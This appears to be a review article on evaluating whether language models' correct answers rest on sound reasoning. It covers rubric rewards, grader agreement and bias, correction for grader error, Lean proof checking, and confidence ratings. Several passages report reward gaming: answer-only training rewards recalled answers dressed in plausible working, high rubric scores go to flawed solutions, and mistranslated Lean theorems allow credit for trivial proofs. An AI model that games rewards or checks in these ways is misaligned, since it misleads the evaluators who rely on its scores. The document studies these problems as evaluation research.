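Developers often train models on mathematics with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem several times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the kind of text that scored well more likely. If the score is 1 for a right final answer and 0 otherwise, then reducing 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes gets the same score as dividing both numbers by their common factor.

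Recalling an answer can bring a model more reward than deriving it. Suppose a model reaches the right answer 20% of the time when it derives it, and 40% of the time when it recalls a number and writes plausible working around it. The model gets twice the reward on average for recalling the number, so training favours that method. This will not help the model with new problems, where there is nothing to recall, but its training score can't reflect that.

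Mang and colleagues tested an alternative they call a rubric reward. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a list of criteria for each training problem, such as checking the conditions of a theorem before using it, or showing how each step leads to the next. The criteria had to allow any valid method. The researchers then trained a small model to score solutions from 0 to 10 against these lists, and used that score as the reward in place of the 1 or 0. They trained both versions of the model the same way apart from the reward.

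Each version had up to 1,024 attempts at every problem of the 2024 AIME. The version trained on final answers reached the right answer at least once on 57.9% of the problems, but reached it with sound reasoning on only 26.7%. So on more than half of the problems it apparently solved, all of its right answers were false positives. For the version trained with the rubric reward, the figures were 83.9% and 62.6%, so that proportion fell to about a quarter.

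The mix of faults also changed. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50, neglected preconditions from 232 to 113, and unverified assumptions from 213 to 167. Errors that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118. Mang and colleagues attribute this increase to longer, more detailed solutions, which have more room for small mistakes. The change seems to be a net improvement, though a strict grader who fails every solution with a false step would miss part of it.

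Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the criteria and also judged whether the final solutions were sound, so its verdicts might have been biased toward solutions that fit its own standards. The researchers compared its verdicts with those of human experts and found no such bias. Among solutions to which the reward gave the top score of 10, 17.6% were still false positives, so a model could learn to write flawed solutions that score highly.

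The experiment compares two ways of training a 4-billion-parameter model, which is small by current standards. Rewarding the derivation led to fewer false positives than rewarding the answer alone. The experiment does not show how many false positives the model produced before training, so we can't tell how many were added by rewarding final answers.

### Engineering problems with known intermediate values

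Engineering problems allow a more mechanical check because their solutions typically involve intermediate values that a computer can calculate in advance. For the volume of a chemical reactor, these might include the outlet concentration and the reaction rate at that concentration. *EngTrace* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) has 150 templates that generate such problems with new numbers each time and calculate the intermediate values and final answer for each problem.

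The 2026 revision of the study tested 11 models on 15 versions of each template. The best models had nearly the same final-answer accuracy, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 98.8%, Claude Sonnet 5 at 98.7% and Kimi K3 at 98.0%. The weakest model, gpt-oss-20b, scored 80.8%.

A program then recalculated all the arithmetic it could read in the solutions. It found at least one apparent error in 0.6% of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's correct answers and 14.3% of Claude Sonnet 5's. The highest rate was 23.2%, for Qwen3-235B. An expert reviewed 189 of the apparent errors and confirmed that 171 were real.

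A model that shows more arithmetic has more chances to make an error. Qwen3-235B displayed about 10 readable calculations per response, Claude Sonnet 5 about 5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash about 3. Dividing each model's rate of flagged answers by its number of calculations gives roughly 2 or 3 flagged answers per hundred calculations for both Qwen and Claude, and 0.2 for DeepSeek. Qwen's higher overall rate therefore comes mostly from showing more calculations, while DeepSeek's arithmetic seems more accurate.

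These slips are rarely wrong reasons in the ordinary sense. A solution can apply the right law, round a product badly in one line and still finish within the tolerance for a correct answer. A wrong law with right numbers is more worrying, and the automatic checks are poor at finding it. The researchers planted 60 misstated rules in solutions with correct answers. The recalculating program and the other fixed checks caught none, and each of four language-model graders caught at most about a third.

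The checks did not do much better on natural mistakes. Three experts checked each step of 300 solutions from five other models. The arithmetic check, combined with a language model that judged the remaining steps, found only 36% of the flawed steps the experts marked in solutions with correct answers. A solution that passes these checks may therefore still contain an error, and the low rates for the best models are probably underestimates.

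This method also reveals false negatives. Up to 25% of the wrong answers from the four weakest models contained every expected intermediate value. Experts who read 137 wrong answers from four models attributed most of them to calculation slips rather than to a wrong formula or a misunderstood problem. In these cases, a score based on the final answer alone understates the model's engineering knowledge.

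### Why the rates differ so much

Taken together, these studies put the unsupported share anywhere from under 1% to over 90%:

| Study | Problems | What makes a reason unsound | Share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gull and colleagues | Textbook engineering | An error in displayed arithmetic | 0.6–23% |
| Dekoninck and colleagues | Competition problems with final answers | An invalid proof, with minor omissions allowed | About 8% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) to 33–40% (o3) |
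| Mang and colleagues | Questions chosen to provoke false positives | Any of six types of fault | 14–48% |
| Advani | School mathematics, science and general knowledge | An average step score below 0.8 | 44–84%, by model and task |
| Sheng and colleagues, with later leaderboard results | Hard inequalities | A failure on any of four checks | 29–92% for the six models above |

Differences between the models explain part of this range. But Gemini 2.5 Pro appears in three of the studies, and its unsupported share was about 8% on the competition problems, 30% on the provocative questions and 36% on the inequalities. The choice of problems and the method of grading can therefore change the result for a single model more than fourfold.

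The choice of problems matters because some answers are much easier to reach without a valid derivation. Setting all the variables equal often gives the best constant in an inequality, and on problems that ask which relation holds, always choosing the most common one gets 26% right. An engineering answer such as 3.47 cubic metres is hard to reach unless nearly every step is correct.

The strictness of the standard has at least as large an effect. In the physics solutions that Yeadon and colleagues collected, changing only the standard lowered the share judged unsupported from 16% to about 1%.

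Advani's threshold is stricter for short solutions than for long ones. A four-step solution with one wrong step fails, but a six-step solution with one wrong step averages 0.83 and passes, even if that step invalidates the whole argument. The highest rate in the study, 83.8%, was for Qwen-2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several articles. Advani suggests that this model's longer solutions gave it more opportunities for error. Longer solutions also reduce the effect of each error on the average, so it is hard to compare rates between models whose solutions differ in length.

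Some of the most striking figures also have different denominators. Grok 3 mini's fall of 65.5 percentage points on the inequality problems is a share of all 200 problems, and the corresponding 92% is a share of its correct answers. Sheng and colleagues found logical gaps in 85% of responses on average, but that figure includes responses with wrong answers. Under the 10,000-token limit, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost only one percentage point when the graders checked its steps, but it had answered just 7% of the problems correctly, so it could have lost at most about seven points.

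Graders also make mistakes, which can make the measured rate of flawed solutions too low or too high. The engineering checks missed most flawed steps, which lowers the rate. On the inequality problems, a solution had to pass four separate graders, so one false alarm was enough to fail it. The calculation grader agreed with human labels on only 71% of the solutions used to test it, compared with 91% to 96% for the other three.

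## Grading the reasons and correcting for grader error

The accuracy of an unsupported share depends on how accurately the grader judges which reasons are sound. The grader can be a human expert, a language model or a formal proof checker, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. Experts can judge almost any reason, but they are slow and expensive. Language models can grade thousands of solutions cheaply, but someone has to measure how often they are wrong. A formal checker can settle whether the steps are valid, but someone must first translate the reason into its formal language, which is rarely possible outside mathematics and software.

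### How far experts agree

Inter-rater agreement is the extent to which graders who mark the same work independently reach the same verdict. For Dekoninck and colleagues, grading the competition proofs took 13 judges four weeks. Two judges marked about a tenth of the proofs, and they agreed on 90.4% of these. If each judge is wrong with probability *p* and their mistakes are independent, they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong:

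(1 − *p*)² + *p*² = 0.904

This makes *p* about 5%. Most disagreements arose because one judge overlooked an error, so clearer instructions would not have prevented them. If some errors are hard for everyone to see, two judges will sometimes miss the same one and agree, and the true error rate is above 5%.

Raw agreement also depends on how often graders would agree by chance. If two graders each pass 90% of solutions at random, they both pass 81% and both fail 1%, so they agree on 82% without reading anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

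κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If these two graders agreed on 90% of solutions, their kappa would be only 0.08 / 0.18, or 0.44. The judges of the competition proofs had a similar raw figure but a much better kappa. About 43% of the proofs were correct, so chance agreement was about 51% and kappa about 0.80. (For the people who classified the ConceptARC rules, it was 0.70.)

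When graders give marks instead of verdicts, a weighted kappa counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. In the quadratic version, a difference of two marks counts four times as much as a difference of one. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) used it in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* for 48 solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, made by planting errors in correct proofs. Two experts marked each solution from 0 to 7. They gave the same mark 58% of the time and were within one mark 85% of the time, and their weighted kappa was 0.76.

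Graders sometimes disagree about what a sound reason must contain, and more careful grading will not resolve this. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) reproduces comments on a Thai bar exam answer that reached the right conclusion without citing the section of the law that decides the case. One examiner wrote that the reasoning omitted this section, while the other thought the section was implicit and the reasoning supported the conclusion. Three language models identified the missing citation but still rated the reasoning acceptable.

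### Language models as graders

Dekoninck and colleagues also had language models judge 292 of the proofs. GPT-5 matched the human verdict on 89.3% of them in a single pass and on 90.8% by majority vote over five passes. These rates are close to the 90.4% agreement between two humans, and the comparison is fair because all three figures measure agreement with a human judge, not accuracy. If the mistakes are independent, GPT-5 and the human judges were each right about 95% of the time.

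The cost was about $118, or 40 cents a proof. Qwen3-235B, an open model, agreed with the human verdict on 81.8% of the proofs in a single pass, for little more than a cent a proof. Since 36% of these proofs were correct, a grader that rejected every proof would have scored 64%, higher than GPT-4.1's 61.4%.

Models were often worse at judging their own proofs than those of other models. For example, o3 judged 76.9% of its own proofs correctly, compared with 85–88% of those by three other models. An evaluator should therefore avoid having a model grade its own answers. On 560 undergraduate-level solutions, GPT-5's accuracy fell to 83.6%.

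Giving a proof partial marks is harder than passing or failing it. With ordinary prompting, none of the models that Ospanov and colleagues tested reached a weighted kappa of 0.70, even with a reference solution and a mark scheme. Without either aid, the best model reached 0.53. Kimi K2.5 gave about two marks too many on average. Gemini 3 Pro improved from 0.46 to 0.63 when it had to argue for each possible mark and then repeatedly rate how fair those marks were. The planted errors may also be harder to find than natural ones, because the surrounding text comes from a correct proof.

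A model's separate "reasoning" score may not measure reasoning. Zhao, Jiao and Xu (2026), in *Beyond Score Accuracy*, analysed marks that three inexpensive models and human instructors had given to 3,041 computer science answers. Each model scored coverage of the key concepts, quality of reasoning and use of terminology, but the correlations between these scores ranged from 0.82 to 0.99, so the reasoning score added little. If an evaluator used the coverage score as the answer tier and the reasoning score as the reason tier, joint accuracy would be close to answer accuracy almost by construction.

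The instructors pointed out a misconception in 15.0% of their comments and the models in 5–7%. For the weakest answers, the instructors' rate rose to 31.5%, while the models' stayed at 5–7%. Zhao and colleagues identified these comments by searching for words such as "incorrect". The instructors also wrote more than twice as much per comment, so part of the gap may come from wording and length.

### The Correct Answer Trap

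Almost two thirds of the proofs that GPT-5 judged were wrong. Flawed reasons behind correct answers can be much rarer, and when they are, even a low rate of false alarms matters a great deal.

In *The Correct Answer Trap*, Imran and Bulathwela (2026) studied this problem with pupils' work from Eedi, a mathematics platform where pupils choose an answer and briefly explain it. A pupil might correctly answer −3 to (−8) − (−5) because "8 minus 5 is 3" and the numbers are negative. The same rule would also give −3 for (−5) − (−8), which equals 3.

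The test set had 2,282 correct answers. Human raters had found the reasoning sound in 2,221 of them and flawed in 61. The researchers compared BERT, an older and much smaller language model that they had trained for the task, with Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma 4 26B:

| Grader | Flawed reasons detected, of 61 | Sound reasons flagged, of 2,221 | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 35 (57.4%) | about 16 (0.7%) | 69% |
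| Gemini 3 Flash | 43 (70.5%) | about 198 (8.9%) | 18% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51 (83.6%) | about 400 (18.0%) | 11% |

Gemini's 43 true detections came with about 198 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in five was right. It flagged 10.6% of the correct answers, but only 2.7% had flawed reasoning. Someone who trusted every flag would overestimate that share about fourfold.

Raw agreement would not reveal this problem, because a grader that passed every explanation would agree with the human raters on 97.3% of the correct answers, but its kappa would be 0.

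The same error rates would matter much less if flawed reasons were common. If 30% of the correct answers had flawed reasoning, Gemini would rightly flag about 21% of the answers and wrongly flag 6%, so more than three quarters of its flags would be right.

Imran and Bulathwela conclude that automatic flagging will not work on its own "at any foreseeable accuracy". Their results for BERT are less discouraging, since about two thirds of its flags were right. But BERT missed 26 of the 61 flawed reasons, and it had trained on other pupils' answers to the same 15 questions, so it might do worse on new questions.

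The instructions to the grader also matter. The models could label an explanation as needing clarification, and Gemini gave this label to 11 of the 61 flawed ones. In an earlier test with a different prompt and without that label, Gemini detected 51 of the same 61 cases (Imran and Bulathwela, 2026, *Catching The Correct Answer Trap*). Removing the mark scheme from Gemma's instructions did not change how many flawed reasons it detected, but raised its false alarm rate from 18.0% to 25.4%. The mark scheme apparently helped Gemma recognise sound methods rather than faulty ones.

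In the earlier study, a correct answer seemed to make an error harder to notice. In a set of model-written solutions to competition mathematics problems, Gemini caught 93.5% of the flawed solutions with wrong answers but only 83% of those with correct answers. The errors behind the correct answers may have been subtler, however. An evaluator could test this by hiding the final answer from the grader, but that is not always possible, because the reasoning may also state the answer. In *Solver to System* (2026), a model judged the reasons other models gave for calling a piece of scientific code invalid, and 89% of the explanations stated the verdict.

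### Graders that are right for the wrong reason

A grader can also reach the right verdict for a bad reason. It might reject a flawed proof because it mistakes a valid step for an error, and its accuracy score would not drop.

*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven models chose right answers for the right reasons. Each model saw pairs of answers to the same question, one with a planted error, and had to choose the better answer and explain its choice. When it chose correctly, Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked whether the explanation identified the error. On a set of difficult pairs, Claude Haiku 4.5 identified the error in 92% of the sampled correct choices and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 44%. The samples were small, with plausible ranges of 75–100% and 11–78%, so the exact ranking is unreliable.

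Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose correctly in 89.7% of these pairs and identified the error in 85.7% of the sampled correct choices. Multiplying the two gives a joint accuracy of 76.9% for the judge itself. The checker agreed with a human on 91.7% of 120 explanations, with a kappa of 0.83. Every time it was wrong in that sample, it had rejected a good explanation, so the true error-identification rate and joint accuracy are probably somewhat higher.

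Judges do better when they can compare an answer with a source. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), models checked answers against documents. When they flagged an error, they pointed to the right passage 94.0–98.5% of the time.

*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) sensibly scores the judge's reason as well as its verdict, as a two-tier item does. The planted fault in these tests is a citation to a document that a newer one has replaced. The judge gets credit only if it names that document and says that it has been replaced. If it reports a content error instead, the researchers count a miss.

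*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) tests whether a model recognises a bad reason that it wrote itself. In the "right for wrong reason" test, the model writes a correct answer with a deliberately flawed justification, then judges the result in a separate prompt. Agreement between the two steps, corrected for chance with a formula of the same form as kappa, averaged 0.58 over ten models. If chance agreement is one half, the two steps agreed about 79% of the time.

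GPT-4o scored 1.00, Gemini 3 Pro 0.90, Claude Opus 4.5 0.33 and GPT-5 −0.05, which is no better than chance. A low score like GPT-5's may mean that the model failed to recognise flawed justifications, or that it failed to write flawed ones and correctly judged what it wrote to be sound.

A high consistency score is not necessarily a good sign either, since a model that applies the same wrong idea when it writes and when it checks is perfectly consistent. When Mancoridis and Hitzig combined the results of all their consistency tests and compared them with medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed, the more consistent models were also more likely to repeat the mistakes.

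### Correcting a measured rate

If an evaluator knows how often a grader errs in each direction, simple algebra can correct the measured share of flawed reasons. Sensitivity is the share of flawed reasons that the grader flags. Specificity is the share of sound reasons that it passes. The flagged reasons consist of detected flaws and false alarms:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

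Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for language-model judges. (They treat "correct" rather than "flawed" as the positive result, so their sensitivity is the specificity used here.)

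Suppose a grader with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9 flags as flawed 20% of the reasons behind a model's correct answers. The true rate is then (0.2 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.1 / 0.7, or about 14%. Out of 1,000 correct answers, about 143 have flawed reasons, and the grader flags 114 of them. It also flags 86 of the 857 sound ones, for a total of 200. The correction gives the number of flawed reasons but doesn't identify them, so an evaluator who wants to study the flawed solutions still has to separate the 114 flawed ones from the 86 sound ones.

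Sensitivity and specificity are estimated from a calibration set that experts have also graded. If that set contains 100 flawed and 100 sound reasons, the 95% range around the 14% estimate is about 6% to 22%. Most of this uncertainty comes from the specificity, because most of the reasons are sound and a small change in the false-alarm rate affects all of them. Any further expert time would therefore be best spent grading more sound reasons.

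It might be better still to do without the model grader. If experts graded 200 randomly chosen answers from the test itself, the range would be about 9% to 19%. Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches for seven model judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two responses is better. None of the judges was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat using the human votes directly, though one was on an easier benchmark. A calibration set has the advantage that an evaluator can reuse it for other models, but only if the grader makes the same mistakes about them.

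### When the correction fails

The correction visibly fails when the grader flags fewer reasons than its false alarms alone would produce, because the formula then gives a negative number. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such results to zero. With a specificity of 91/94, this happens whenever the flagged rate is below 3.2%. If sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, the grader is close to guessing, and the formula divides by a number near zero, which magnifies every error in the estimates.

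A more dangerous failure is a wrong estimate that looks plausible. This can happen because the formula assumes that the grader has the same sensitivity and specificity on the answers under test as on the calibration set. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, checked this assumption for two small models' answers to biology questions. With Mistral Large as the judge, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B. When both models shared one calibration, a corrected comparison in the study ranked the less accurate model first with high confidence. Reusing a calibration set saves expert time, but Fiedler points out that checking whether the reuse is justified requires expert labels for each model.

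The grader and the model being tested may also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that model judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company or family, because the judges accepted wrong answers they would have given themselves.

Suppose that 30% of a model's correct answers have flawed reasons, and that the grader has a sensitivity of 0.8 on the calibration set but only 0.4 on this model's flaws, because it makes the same mistakes as the model. With a specificity of 0.9, it flags 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 19%, of the correct answers. Correcting this figure with the calibration sensitivity gives 13%, less than half the true rate, and the error can't be seen from the result. Only expert grading of this model's own solutions would reveal it, and only if the experts don't make the same mistakes.

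A panel of judges helps less than its size suggests because the judges' errors are correlated. Under a standard formula, *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation *r* carry as much information as *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, making them equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the correlation was 0.39, making nine judges equivalent to 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with an expected count of less than one if their errors had been independent.

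Using a different type of grader may not fix the errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 cases that a decision model, a cheaper kind of judge, had confidently misjudged. Three language models had judged the same cases, and they repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, against about 121 expected. One possible explanation is that some of the human labels were questionable and the judges had read the criteria correctly in those cases.

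### Formal proof checkers

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. It checks that every step follows from definitions, axioms and earlier results, so a proof that passes has no invalid or missing steps. Neither the proof's style nor a misconception shared by the grader and test-taker affects the check, and the result needs no correction for sensitivity or specificity.

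A Lean check covers only what someone has written in Lean, which may differ from the reason under test. Lean will accept a valid proof that 16/64 equals 1/4 even if the pupil got the answer by crossing out the 6s. To test his reason, someone has to state his rule as a theorem about all two-digit numerators and denominators where the numerator's last digit is the denominator's first. That theorem is false, because crossing out the 2s in 12/24 gives 1/4 instead of 1/2. *FaithSieve* (2026) therefore counts a Lean result as strong evidence only if it concerns the same step as the original proof and the formal statement means the same as the original claim.

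*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) shows how easily the meaning can change, using the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set (a closed interval, for example) attains its maximum. This means the set contains a point *x* where the function is at least as large as at every point *y*. One faulty Lean version omits the condition that the set is not empty. That version is false, because an empty set contains no such point, so nobody can prove it and the mistake will probably be noticed. Another version reverses the order, so that for every *y* there only has to be some *x* where the function is at least as large. This is trivially true, since *x* can be *y* itself. A model could prove it in one line and get credit for the real theorem.

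Such mistakes are common when programs do the translation. *Lean-GAP* (2026) cites a project in which 60.7% of the Lean statements with valid syntax failed a check of their meaning. People make them too, and *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found that some problems in a well-known benchmark were easier in their Lean versions than in the originals. *AIProver* (2026) has a model match each clause of the original theorem to a part of the Lean statement, then look for anything in the Lean statement that the original doesn't contain. That may catch many errors, but it relies on a language model's judgement again.

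Translating a proof can remove the error a grader is looking for. *LeanSide* (2026) turns students' proofs into Lean step by step. Experts found that it had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) but 22 of 117 incorrect ones (19%). In 12 cases, a student had made a small mistake, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes. Lean rejected the translated statement, and the program revised it until Lean accepted it, removing the student's error. A grader that relied on the translation would have passed those steps.

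Even with a faithful translation, one valid proof doesn't show whether the model could prove the theorem again. When Dekoninck and colleagues had o4-mini write eight proofs for each of a set of hard problems and pick the best through pairwise comparisons, its success rate rose from 26% to 47%. A formal checker makes selection easier still, because it can discard every failed attempt automatically. A model that succeeds in 1% of attempts has a 95% chance of producing at least one valid proof in 300 attempts. To measure how reliably a model proves a theorem, an evaluator has to count the failed attempts too.

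## Adding a confidence rating to the answer and the reason

A pupil who guesses both parts of the magnesium oxide item correctly gives the same answers as one who understands the chemistry. A pupil who wrongly picks "weak forces between molecules" may firmly believe that magnesium oxide consists of molecules, or may also be guessing. The pupil who holds that belief has to unlearn it, while the one who guessed may only need the lesson.

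One way to tell them apart is to ask how sure they are. Hasan, Bagayoko and Kelley (1999) proposed identifying misconceptions by combining each multiple-choice answer with a rating of the student's certainty. This sorts responses into four groups:

| | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | Knowledge | Lucky guess |
| **Wrong answer** | Misconception | Lack of knowledge |

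There is no sharp boundary between the two kinds of wrong answer. *Addressing misconceptions in university physics* (Majidy, 2024) gives the example of technical terms. A student who has never met a term has a knowledge gap, and one who attaches a wrong idea to it may have a misconception, but the same student can have both problems at once.

### From three tiers to four

Hasan's table needs only an answer and a rating. Test writers later added the rating to two-tier items as a third tier, where the student rates how sure he is of his answer and reason together. This single rating is misleading when he is sure of one and not the other. Suppose he knows that magnesium oxide can line a furnace and guesses, correctly, that ionic forces are the reason. If he rates himself "sure", his score will show an understanding he doesn't have. Kaltakci Gurel and colleagues conclude that three-tier tests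 can therefore overestimate both understanding and misconceptions, and underestimate lack of knowledge.

A four-tier test asks for two ratings, one for the answer and one for the reason. If the student is unsure of either, the verdict is lack of knowledge, whatever he chose. If he is sure of both, it depends on his choices:

| Answer | Reason | Verdict if sure of both |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Scientific understanding |
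| Right | Wrong | False positive, rarely a misconception |
| Wrong | Right | False negative |
| Wrong | Wrong | Misconception, rarely a slip |

Under these strict rules, twelve of the sixteen combinations of right or wrong and sure or unsure count as lack of knowledge. This category includes a student who gets both the answer and the reason right but is unsure, and one who picks the right answer and a wrong reason but is unsure. The second student lacks the understanding just as much as a confident student who makes the same choices, so the table gives a lower count of false positives than comparing answer accuracy with joint accuracy would. Four-tier tests also take longer, and a student's answer can still influence which reason he picks.

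### Red blood cells in Leiden

Versteeg, Wijnen-Meijer and Steendijk (2019), in *Informing the uninformed*, gave 81 second-year biomedical students at Leiden University a four-tier test on the heart and circulation. For each of the four items, students answered yes or no, chose a reason from a list of four to six, and rated their confidence in each choice on a five-point scale from "very unsure (complete guess)" to "very sure (almost 100%)".

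One item states, correctly, that a red blood cell takes less time to pass through the lungs than through the rest of the body. The student then completes the sentence "Because the pulmonary circulation and the systemic circulation are connected in series and ...". The correct ending is that the lungs' circulation holds less blood. Since the two circulations are in series, the same flow passes through both, and the average time a cell spends in each is the volume of blood it holds divided by the flow. The other endings concern resistance, pressure, viscosity, velocity and flow.

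On this item, 75.6% of the students gave the right answer but only 29.3% also gave the right reason, so the unsupported share was 61%. If every student had guessed, half would have got the yes/no question right and one in twelve would have got both parts right. After Versteeg and colleagues corrected for guessing, the figures were 51.2% and 22.9%, and the unsupported share was still 55%.

The first item, on heart failure, was easier, with 91.5% getting the answer right and 54.9% getting both the answer and the reason right. Over all four items, the mean score fell from 3.07 out of 4 to 1.57 when the reason also had to be right, so about half of the right answers lacked the right reason.

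The researchers then sorted the responses using Hasan's table, first by the answer alone and then by the answer and reason together. They counted "fairly sure" and "very sure" as high confidence, and "in doubt" as low.

| | Answer only | Answer and reason |
|---|---|---|
| Right, high confidence | 48.8% | 29.9% |
| Right, low confidence (lucky guess) | 27.7% | 8.8% |
| Wrong, low confidence (lack of knowledge) | 13.1% | 32.6% |
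| Wrong, high confidence (misconception) | 10.4% | 28.7% |

Misconceptions nearly tripled, rising by 18.3 percentage points, but much of this increase comes from Versteeg and colleagues counting a right answer with a wrong reason as a misconception when the student is confident. Confident right responses fell by 18.9 points, so most of the new misconceptions were probably answers of this kind. Under the four-tier rules above, a student who gave such an answer and was sure of both choices would be a false positive, and would only rarely have a misconception.

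The distinction matters for the red-blood-cell item, where 11.1% of the students answered correctly and chose the reason that the flow is the same in both circulations, with an average confidence of 3.61 out of 5. That reason is true, but it is only half of the correct argument. These students had not explained why the time is shorter, but their choice doesn't show that they held a false belief about blood flow.

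The table also gives a rough idea of how well confidence alone would have identified right answers that lacked the right reason. If few students moved between high and low confidence when the reason was added, about 39% of the confident right answers lacked the right reason, compared with about 68% of the unsure ones. A teacher who discarded every unsure right answer would have lowered the share without the right reason only from 49% to about 39%. Average confidence differed little, at 3.67 when both the answer and the reason were right and 3.21 otherwise. The difference was 0.27 points after adjusting for students' general confidence.

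Students may also have read the scale differently. On the yes/no questions, 5.9% of the ratings were below "in doubt (50/50)", although anyone who thinks "yes" is probably wrong should answer "no". The four items covered topics chosen because misconceptions about them are common, so the results can't show how many misconceptions these students held about physiology in general.

### Getting a confidence rating from a model

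An evaluator can get a language model's confidence in at least three ways:

- **Stated number.** The evaluator asks the model for a probability that its answer is right.
- **Token probability.** A model assigns a probability to every possible next token. On a multiple-choice item, the evaluator reads the probabilities of the letters A to D, rescales them to add up to 1, and takes the highest.
- **Agreement across runs.** The evaluator asks the same question several times. If eight of ten runs give the same answer, the confidence is 80%.

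Evaluators usually judge these measures by their calibration. A well-calibrated model is right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compared the three measures, and a fourth based on hedging words such as "probably", on multiple-choice questions in seven languages. Token probability was the best calibrated and the stated number was the worst. But the companies behind the strongest models often do not release token probabilities.

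The measures can disagree for several reasons. The simplest is that asking for a probability changes the prompt, which can change the model's answer, so the measures may apply to different answers. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026), models chose the same option under the prompt for a stated number and the prompt for token probability on only 73% of multiple-choice questions in African languages.

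Even for a fixed answer, token probability depends on the text that comes before it. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took answers that five small open models had given on four sets of questions, and read the probability of each answer in different contexts. After the bare question, the average was 0.149. After the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which asked for a best guess and its probability, it was 0.732. (A model that sees only a question may be about to write a full sentence, which makes a bare name an unlikely way to begin.)

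Token probability also ranked the answers differently in the two contexts. In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the right answer had the higher token probability 57% of the time in the first context and 76% in the second. It had the higher stated number 70% of the time, so the stated number looks better than token probability in the first context and worse in the second. By this measure, the better signal clearly switched in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set.

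Stated confidence can also be unreliable. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with ten options, and they got 16–29% of the questions right. Their average stated confidence was 60–78 percentage points above their accuracy and 25–60 points above their token probability. Almost every wrong answer from such a model would count as a misconception in Hasan's table. The token probabilities suggest that many came from ignorance instead, since the mismatch was worst where the model had spread its probability over several options.

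Agreement across runs depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of each token is. At temperature zero, a model nearly always takes the most probable token, so it may repeat an answer that is only slightly more probable than the next one. At a higher temperature, repeated runs quickly reveal a blind guess. If a model guesses at random among four options on each run and is right once, the chance that it gives the same answer in all four of the next runs is 1 in 256.

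A chain of thought makes token probability even harder to interpret as confidence. Once a model has written "so the total is 12", the token 12 is very likely as its final answer, even if the working is wrong.

### How much a model's confidence reveals

Hasan's table needs more than good calibration. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) compares two imaginary models. The first reports 90% confidence in every answer and is right 90% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help identify the wrong answers. The second is right 80% of the time and reports 95% confidence when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. It is overconfident on average, but its confidence completely separates right answers from wrong ones.

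Cacioli therefore measures how informative confidence is:

informativeness = *I*(correctness; confidence) / *H*(correctness)

Here *H* is the uncertainty about whether an answer is right, and *I* is the part of that uncertainty removed by knowing the model's confidence. The first imaginary model scores 0. A model would score 1 if its confidence always showed whether its answer was right.

The study tested four open models on 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures, for a total of 224,000 answers, and used each answer's average token probability as its confidence. On the trivia questions, informativeness ranged from 0.15 for Gemma-2 9B to 0.30 for the base version of Llama 3 8B, which was not trained to follow instructions. Informativeness was lower for all four models on a second set of questions. Among the trivia subjects, it was lowest on science and technology for every model.

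Cacioli also reports the accuracy of the more confident half of each model's trivia answers, which is enough to fill in Hasan's table if the confidence cut-off is at the median:

| | Llama 3 8B, base | Gemma-2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Right, high confidence | 37% | 40% |
| Right, low confidence | 11% | 23% |
| Wrong, low confidence | 39% | 27% |
| Wrong, high confidence | 13% | 10% |

The names of the four groups do not fit these questions well. Unsure right answers make up 23% of Llama's right answers and 36% of Gemma's, and under Hasan's table they would count as lucky guesses. But these questions have no list of options, so a random guess would almost never be right. Most of these answers must rest on some knowledge, even if only enough to make one name more likely than another. The median cut-off is also arbitrary, since it counts every model as confident in exactly half of its answers.

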